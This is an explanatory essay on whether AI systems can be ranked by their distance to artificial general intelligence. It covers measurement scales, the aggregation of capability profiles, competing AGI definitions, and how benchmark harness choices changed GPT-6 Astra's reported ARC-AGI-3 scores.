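# Whether AI systems can be ranked by distance to artificial general intelligence

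## What it means to call one system closer to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people across most or all cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact criterion. The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future weapons by the physicist Mark Gubrud. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote his definition: systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can do nearly any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Around 2001 the AI researcher Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same words to Ben Goertzel as the title for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls a working title of "Real AI", and counts among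 the new name's strengths its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to capture with IQ tests. The term caught on with researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

People have practical reasons for ranking systems against AGI. Burnell and colleagues, writing at Google DeepMind, argue that without a measure of how close AGI is, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers to write good rules. The question has also had financial stakes, because an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft once made AGI a contractual trigger. That trigger was gone by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual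 concept", as Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman nonetheless welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The definition matters because, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

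A system here means a trained model together with its tools, instructions and surrounding software. Judging which of two systems is closer to AGI seems to require less than judging whether either has reached it, because the comparison doesn't depend on exactly where AGI begins. It does depend on agreement about what counts as getting closer, and people often disagree about what kind of distance they mean.

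### Three senses of distance

Distance to AGI can mean how far a system's ability, as measured by test scores, falls below the level that counts as AGI. It can also mean the time or work still needed, or the design changes still needed, such as adding a component that nobody yet knows how to build. Speakers switch between these meanings. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Astra release, three OpenAI executives gave different answers about progress. One said before the end of the year, one said 80%, and Brockman spoke of a spiritual concept. Converting between a date, which describes time, and a percentage, which describes measured ability or perhaps work done, requires a theory of how progress happens.

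Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use all three senses separately. For measured ability, they use the AGI Score from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which compares models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities and puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. For time, Khoja's own estimate is a 50% chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He writes in a later note to the essay that newer models have made him more confident. For design, Khoja and Hiscott sort each remaining gap by what would close it: routine engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

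Their figures make it easy to build a case where the senses disagree. Long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from new experience, earned both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero. The ten abilities carry equal weight, so memory storage accounts for 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost. Khoja and Hiscott expect routine engineering to recover the other 33 and think that memory storage needs a breakthrough. Now imagine two successors. System A matches the educated adult on the nine other abilities and still stores nothing, so it scores 90%. System B is GPT-5 with the memory problem solved and nothing else improved, so it scores 67%. A is nearer in measured ability by 23 points. B is nearer in design, because routine engineering would finish it while A waits for a discovery. Which of them is nearer in time depends on how soon the discovery comes, and neither score contains that information.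 (The sorting of gaps is itself a forecast and may be wrong. The example only needs some gaps to take a new idea and others not.)

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, took the same distinction much further. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, retells an analogy he took from his brother Stuart, that seeing every improvement in a program as progress towards AI was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey did get physically closer to the moon, but it had made no progress towards designing a rocket, because climbing taller trees doesn't lead to one. Mitchell uses the story to challenge the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. The analogy works well as a warning, but it rests on the premise that climbing cannot reach the goal, which is disputed for current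 systems. Khoja and Hiscott expect more progress of the current kind to close most of the remaining gaps.

### What the numbers must support

Even if everyone agrees to use measured ability, "closer", "twice as close" and "57% of the way" require the numbers to have different properties. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard classification, which sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

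- A nominal scale only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts.
- An ordinal scale gives an order and nothing more. Mineral hardness on the Mohs scale runs from 1 to 10, and any other numbers in the same order would serve as well.
- An interval scale also has equal steps. It allows only changes of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- A ratio scale has a true zero as well, and allows only x′ = ax. Length and mass are examples.

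The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* warns against reading too much into a number. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

Calling one system closer to AGI than another requires only an order and agreement on which end of it is AGI. Calling it twice as close requires comparable intervals and a fixed endpoint. If s is a system's score and E is the score that counts as AGI, the remaining distance is E − s. Changing the scale's unit and zero turns s into as + b and E into aE + b, so the distance becomes a(E − s) and the ratio between two systems' distances stays the same. Similarly, one deadline can be twice as near as another even though calendars count years from an arbitrary start. Saying that a system is 57% of the way to AGI also requires a fixed starting point O, because it means that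 (s − O)/(E − O) is 0.57.

Both of the stronger claims fail if the intervals between scores aren't comparable. Suppose one system scores 75 and another 50 on a test where 100 counts as AGI. The gaps are 25 and 50, so the better system looks twice as close. Squaring every score and dividing by 100 leaves 0 and 100 unchanged, but the two scores become 56.25 and 25. The gaps are now 43.75 and 75, so the better system is only about 1.7 times as close, though the order is the same. A test with fewer easy questions and more hard ones can change scores in much this way without changing which system ranks higher. The same rescaling turns AGI Scores of 27% and 57% into about 7% and 32%, so a model that was more than halfway to AGI is now about a third of the way.

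"57% of the points" describes a test result exactly, but "57% of the way" also assumes that every point covers an equal share of the distance to AGI. Stevens thought that intelligence scales were ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. He wrote that averaging on an ordinal scale is strictly improper but often leads to fruitful results, and that the averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. A percentage towards AGI might be useful on the same terms, but anyone who quotes one should have some reason to think that the steps are roughly equal.

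### Ranking on several abilities at once

So far each system has had one score. But AGI concerns many abilities, and testers first get a capability profile, which is a system's separate scores on several abilities. Here are three invented profiles.

| System | Reasoning | Memory | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Y | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Z | 90 | 30 | 70 |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. X dominates Y because it is better on all three dimensions. Z beats both X and Y on reasoning and vision but loses to both on memory, so dominance does not rank Z against either of them.

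A ranking is a total order if any two systems can be compared, and a partial order if some pairs cannot. Scores on a single ability give a total order, ties aside. Dominance over several abilities generally gives a partial order, and in this one X ranks above Y, while Z cannot be ranked against either. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a paper on comparing optimisation algorithms, traces the problem of merging several total orders into one to the eighteenth-century voting theorists Borda and Condorcet.

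To place Z, someone has to choose a rule of aggregation, which combines several scores into one number. Z comes second by average score, with 63.3 against 70 for X and 50 for Y. It comes last by lowest score, with 30, on the reasoning that a system is only as good as its weakest part. It comes first by the number of abilities on which it leads, with two. X ranks above Y under all three rules. Rules that build a ranking from pairwise comparisons can also fail in other ways. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the comparisons can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, or the ranking can shift when the set of models changes. The paper also proves that well-behaved rankings are possible when the orders on the separate metrics fit certain patterns, so whether these problems arise depends on the systems and metrics being compared.

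Dominance also has the advantage of needing only an ordinal scale for each ability. X still dominates Y if we renumber the reasoning, memory and vision scores in any way that keeps their order. But such a renumbering can change which system has the higher average. If we cube every score in the table and divide by 10,000, which again leaves 0 and 100 unchanged, X averages 35.7 and Z averages 36.6. Z has then overtaken X, although the systems rank the same as before on every ability.

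However, dominance often leaves two systems unranked. If two systems' scores on k abilities were independent draws with no ties, the chance that either dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 1 in 4 for three abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. Real abilities are not independent, since a better-trained model tends to improve on many of them together, and the more they rise together, the more often one system dominates another. Much of the argument about ranking depends on how strongly abilities rise together, which is an empirical question.

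### The positions in dispute

Many people who build rankings treat one scale as good enough, at least in practice. For language models, the evidence for this is respectable. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compares two overall rankings of 603 model configurations and finds a Spearman rank correlation of 0.970, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The Kendall correlation of 0.862 means that, ignoring ties, the two lists put about 93 of every 100 pairs in the same order. They agree less at the top. At their maximum effort settings, Muse Spark 1.3 is third and Claude Opus 5 sixth on one list, and their positions are reversed on the other. The correlations call for some caution because the 603 configurations include single models at several effort settings, and because two lists can agree closely while leaving out the same abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model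 one number and finds that it predicts scores well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. The same paper notes that one model may lead in coding and trail in multimodal understanding.

A narrower position is that one scale works only among similar systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the profiles of current AI systems across eight dimensions and found that they had broadly the same shape and differed mainly in overall level. Language and semantic memory were among the strongest abilities in nearly every system, and action planning and object permanence were among the weakest. When two profiles have the same shape but different levels, one is higher on nearly every dimension, so almost any sensible way of combining the scores gives the same ranking. That would explain why single scales work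 so well for language models, but it gives no reason to expect them to work for a system with a differently shaped profile. Musser's article contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. To rank both on one scale, someone has to decide how much breadth counts relative to level.

The most sceptical position is that no scale works and that systems should be compared on separate dimensions instead. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that abilities can trade off against each other. The changeable minds that help young children learn quickly and flexibly also make them poor long-term planners, and she expects similar limits in machines. If she is right, designers will often have to weaken one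 ability to strengthen another, and profiles like Z's will be common. Some sceptics add that a general system with half its parts missing cannot be meaningfully scored.

One can prefer profiles without going as far as Gopnik. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) treats the list of scores, one for each family of abilities such as reasoning, memory or tool use, as the primary result and a single number as optional. It still counts a system as AGI if it passes a set of thresholds. Burnell and colleagues also propose a profile, comparing a system with a sample of adults on each of ten faculties. With either scheme, a tester could report that one system dominates another, or that a system has passed every threshold. For Z and X, the tester would report both sets of scores, and which system is closer to AGI would remain open until somebody defended a rule for deciding.

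## How the definition of AGI and the choice of what to test change the order

A ranking by distance to AGI depends on the definition of AGI and the choice of tests. Both choices come before deciding how to combine scores, and either can reverse the order of two systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) groups the definitions in use into five families by what each counts as an achievement.

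- Task-performance definitions count the cognitive tasks that a system does as well as people or better.
- Economic definitions count paid work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes OpenAI's charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Ladders of levels give a system a place among named stages, usually by how well it performs and over how wide a range.
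- Cognitive-profile definitions require a system to match people on every item in a fixed list of mental abilities. The AGI Score takes this approach, with a well-educated adult as the standard.
- Learning-efficiency definitions set aside what a system can already do and count how little experience it needs to learn something new. The AI researcher François Chollet developed this approach, and the ARC-AGI benchmarks apply it.

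Suppose one model drafts good contracts but cannot learn an unfamiliar card game, while another drafts bad contracts but learns any new game within a few hands. The first is closer to AGI if AGI is defined by economic value, and the second is closer if it is defined by learning efficiency. People who agree on every test result can therefore rank the two models differently.

An economic definition can reorder systems that haven't changed. Aguilera Briones points out that a machine may displace a worker because it is cheap and works at scale, not because it matches human thought. If cost counts, a price cut brings a model closer to AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, adds in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A change in any of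 these would also change what counts as AGI.

Task performance can seem a sufficient measure when a system does expert work across many jobs, but the people making claims about the system usually choose the tasks. A cognitive profile is harder to rig because psychologists settled the list of abilities before the dispute about AI began. It is unclear, though, whether a test built for people measures the same thing in a machine. Learning-efficiency tests catch systems that do well only on familiar material, but they may measure only skill at one kind of puzzle.

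Aguilera Briones rates the families on how well each could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. The criteria are whether the definition yields a test that competent judges would agree on, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, and specifies whom or what the system must match, and whether the rule keeps its meaning over time.

| Family | Testable | Requires breadth | Explicit on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
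|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Cognitive profile | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Learning efficiency | high | high | partial | high | partial |

No family rates highest on every criterion, and none rates high on stability. The definitions form only a partial order. The economic family dominates task performance, and the other three dominate the economic family. But levels cannot be ranked against profiles or learning efficiency, because levels do better on autonomy and worse on testability and the standard. Aguilera Briones declines to add the ratings up. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the ratings are open to challenge. A definition with a low rating is poor at settling disputes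 but may still be right about intelligence.

The paper then applies all five families of definitions to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could succeed under the task-performance definition, given a favourable list of tasks. It was undecided under the economic definition, for lack of evidence that AI had broadly replaced labour. It failed under the other three. The profile definition, for example, also uses a well-educated adult as the standard, but it requires parity on every ability, and the models of the time had severe deficits in long-term memory.

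The verdict on learning efficiency was based on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the private problems in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. By November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in its *Results*. The competition and the listing used different conditions, but the verdict no longer holds on that test.

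### Ladders of levels

Definitions that divide AGI into levels seem the easiest to rank by, since every system gets a level. The best known comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, which rates systems on performance and generality. The performance levels are emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), competent, expert and virtuoso (set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults), and superhuman (better than everyone). The generality scale separates narrow systems, built for a defined set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Levels of AGI* grades autonomy separately. It placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI" and no public system at "Competent AGI".

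A superhuman but narrow chess engine rates higher on performance than an emerging but general chatbot but lower on generality, so neither dominates the other and the two cannot be ranked on that basis. General systems can be ordered by performance level, but all systems at the same level tie. Assigning a level also requires a list of tasks, and Aguilera Briones observes that the DeepMind researchers described what a suitable set of benchmarks would need but did not supply one.

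OpenAI's ladder, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, has a single axis with five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

The objection to such a ladder is that a system may reach a higher level before a lower one. The levels rank systems only if every system at a given level can also do everything the lower levels require. Psychologists call a set of test questions with this property a Guttman scale. OpenAI's levels name different abilities, not increasing amounts of one ability, so a system at one level won't necessarily have the abilities below it.

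GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is a good test case. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, which sounds like the work of an innovator. Yet it officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games, where OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Working out an unfamiliar game and acting on the result belongs with the reasoners and agents. (OpenAI blames much of the low score on the software around the model, a dispute that returned with its next release.)

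Someone could place Sol on the ladder by the highest level at which it has done anything, or by the highest level with no gaps beneath it. The first method puts Sol ahead of an imaginary assistant that reasons and acts reliably but has never discovered anything, while the second puts Sol behind it. The ladder has no rule for choosing between these methods, so it leaves open the same question as the profiles of X and Z.

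### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows how much a claim about AGI can leave unspecified. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). The company did not officially call the model AGI, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described AGI as "almost this blurry thing". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, which is a prediction about opinion that could come true whichever definition is right.

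Jensen Huang announced on 6 September, without such hedging, that AGI had arrived, and within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts. Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim, because Astra's training used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, as Revell (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

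Other people's verdicts followed from their standards. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. His standard for AGI is all human cognitive abilities, so a few such failures would rule a system out. Forrester, a consultancy, accepted that AGI had arrived, at a barely competent level, and accused independent critics of shifting the standard towards superintelligence. Johnson did not think Astra was AGI on the public evidence, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but conceded that it was "sort of" here.

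Brockman and *A Definition of AGI* disagree about how to judge memory. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model stores memories in its weights, the numbers it learns in training, or writes them on a scratchpad. He cares whether the system learns and adapts. *A Definition of AGI* tests for the underlying abilities because a system can get through a general task by compensating for one that it lacks. A model with no memory of its own and an excellent note-taking system could be close to AGI by Brockman's standard and still score zero on the paper's measure of memory storage.

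The AGI Society responded to Huang and Brockman by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It found no generally accepted test, and OpenAI's published scores for Astra varied widely. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A selective reader could use these scores to present Astra as close to AGI or as less than halfway there.

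Astra had no result of its own on some proposed tests. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can converse like a person, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something its designers cannot explain by how they designed it. The Society's list also includes Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. Astra's published results covered reasoning, computer use, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which shows whether a system can make coffee. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

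Whoever compiles a ranking has to count missing results as failures, leave them out or fill them in from a related model. Each option can change the order. For instance, leaving out every test that needs a body favours language models over robots.

Even when both systems have results, their order depends on the test. Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the two models tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The order can also change between two benchmarks from the same maker. In ARC Prize's listing, GPT-5.6 scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% to 90.4%) but lower on ARC-AGI-3 (7.8% to 30.2%).

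Those last figures also show the effect of changing the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, with each generation building on the one before. By that measure, GPT-5.6 had closed more than nine-tenths of the gap or almost none of it, depending on the generation of the test. Making tests harder is a reasonable response to better systems, but percentages from different generations do not measure distance to the same point.

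Small gaps between scores call for caution. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run.

### Whether the model or the system is being ranked

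OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Another correct score for the model is 62.7%, measured with a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it a task, keeps its state and carries out its actions.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, infer the goal and plan. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it.

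The foundation ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings, four of which are shown here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
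|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing its reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run in the Standard harness.

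OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from only a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

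The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize chose a plain harness to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build task-specific software around it. Tests with Duke University support that choice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, and the people who wrote the harness had supplied much of the solution.

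But no harness is neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it tests them under conditions they weren't built for. The 62.7% is also the score of a system, Astra plus ARC Prize's minimal software. Chollet's rule, given in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, allows general settings that are open to every customer and excludes anything custom-made for the benchmark. He admits that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. His rule handles the Duke example well, but testers must still choose between comparing models under identical conditions and comparing each under the conditions that suit it.

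That choice can affect the order. The Decoder's headline has Sol overtaking Claude Opus 5, but Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from a different, semi-private set. This weakens the comparison, since even in the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. TNW reports that Nvidia later built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. Astra leads Opus 5 by more than 30 points if both use ARC Prize's official setup, and by little or nothing if each has its most helpful harness, though Nvidia's might not pass Chollet's test.

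The easiest mistake is to compare one kind of score with the other. TNW found that the most repeated comparison, which it had also printed, was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The first score used the Provider Adapter and the second used the Standard harness. ARC Prize's listing makes the same mistake easy because it has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, where GPT-6's 99.95% matches the adapter result and GPT-5.6's 7.78% matches the standard one.

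Whether Astra has reached human level on this benchmark depends on the harness and on which humans it is compared with. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7%, well short of perfect, and ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games. That is still above the 48% OpenAI estimates for the average tester, if that estimate also holds for the semi-private games.

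ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. One compares models through the same minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. The foundation considers Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The benchmark no longer ranks the leading models well, because by November GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

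People can also credit one system with another's work. Within days of the Astra claims, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. Taking the best score on each ability from all of a company's models gives a profile that no single system can match and that may dominate them all. OpenAI could connect the two models and enter the combination as one system. That system would have to take the tests itself, and the tests would partly measure how well it chose a model for each task.

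## How separate scores are combined into one number

People who agree on the definition of AGI, the tests and the harness can still disagree about which system is closer to AGI if they combine the scores differently. The AGI Score is a simple average, and much of the criticism of it concerns the information lost in averaging.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* takes its ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. The paper divides each ability's 10 points among narrower tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. A system's AGI Score is the sum of its points.

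| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
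| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Even within one ability, the total does not show where the points came from. Both models earned their 4 points for retrieval by producing ideas and words fluently, and neither earned any of the 4 points available for avoiding made-up facts. The scores also involve some judgement, because the paper specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. The researchers accept that graders may reach different totals.

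"A Definition of AGI" uses equal weights to reward breadth, and says that other weights could be reasonable. It also warns that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% but stored no new memories would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. It therefore recommends publishing the separate scores along with the total. Elsewhere the paper compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. An average fits that comparison poorly, because high scores in some areas can offset a very low score in another.

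In August 2026, the project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that uses the definition to track the industry's progress, but the dashboard ranks individual models by their average on other benchmarks. Other measures include newer models. For example, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index scored GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.55.

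The two published profiles cannot show whether averaging is a good rule. GPT-5 scores better than GPT-4 on seven measures and ties on the other three, so any rule that never penalises an improvement will rank GPT-5 at least as high.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Suppose system A scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities, and system B scores 60 on all of them. A has the higher average, 70 against 60. Whether A is closer to AGI depends on compensability, which is how much a scoring rule lets a strength make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that the AGI Score allows too much compensability. It proposes "coherent sufficiency" instead, which requires a general system to be reasonably good at every essential ability.

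A family of averages called generalized means makes the strictness adjustable. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the generalized mean is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Lowering p further gives low scores more influence, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. B's scores are all 60, so it gets 60 for any p.

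| Exponent p | Name | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | | 62.5 | 60 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 52 | 60 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 30 | 60 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 10 | 60 |

The order of A and B changes at a p of about 0.37, even though neither system changes, because p reflects a choice about how much a strength should count against a weakness.

That answer should depend on what the abilities are for. If each job uses one ability, and the four kinds of job are equally common, the arithmetic mean is the share of jobs a system can do, so A does more of them. If every job needs all four abilities in turn, and each score is an independent chance of getting through that step, then A completes about 7% of jobs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and B about 13%. The geometric mean gives the same ranking as this product. Real work is a mixture of both kinds of job, and some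 abilities can stand in for others. For instance, models with no long-term memory can use very long contexts instead. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they are expensive and fail on tasks lasting days or weeks. A workaround that succeeds on an afternoon's task still has some value, though.

Fourati does not choose a single p. The proposed measure is the average height of the curve between p = −1 and p = 1:

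½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati takes GPT-5's ordinary total as 58%, one point above the published figure.) A scores about 51 and B stays at 60, so B ranks higher. Integrating over a range of exponents avoids having to justify a single exponent, but the range still has to be justified. If it ran from 0 to 1, A would average 62 and rank above B.

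Fourati supports the stricter measure by pointing out that its results resemble scores on hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5's 24% is near the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is near its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and a different choice of test would have favoured the ordinary average or neither measure. For example, GPT-5.1, a close relative of GPT-5, scored 88.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

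Compensability matters because it changes the order of real models. Fourati's appendix lists results on 17 benchmarks for four models from 2025. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2 against 56.5, but a lower geometric mean, 39.7 against 42.3. Most of the reversal comes from one test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 would lead on both means. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best score on 16 of the 17 benchmarks, comes first on both means.

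The geometric mean can also exaggerate small differences, because it depends on the ratios between scores. On a set of very hard competition problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 and Claude 1.6, and that gap of 0.6 points counts as much as a gap between 50 and 80. Using the geometric mean to penalize serious weaknesses therefore also magnifies noise in very low scores.

### What to do about zeros

GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its whole geometric mean zero. Fourati deals with this by replacing any score below one millionth with one millionth, which the paper interprets as the smallest competence a test could detect. The replacement sounds like a technicality, but it has a large effect. These are the geometric means of the published profiles, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

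| Floor | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 39% |

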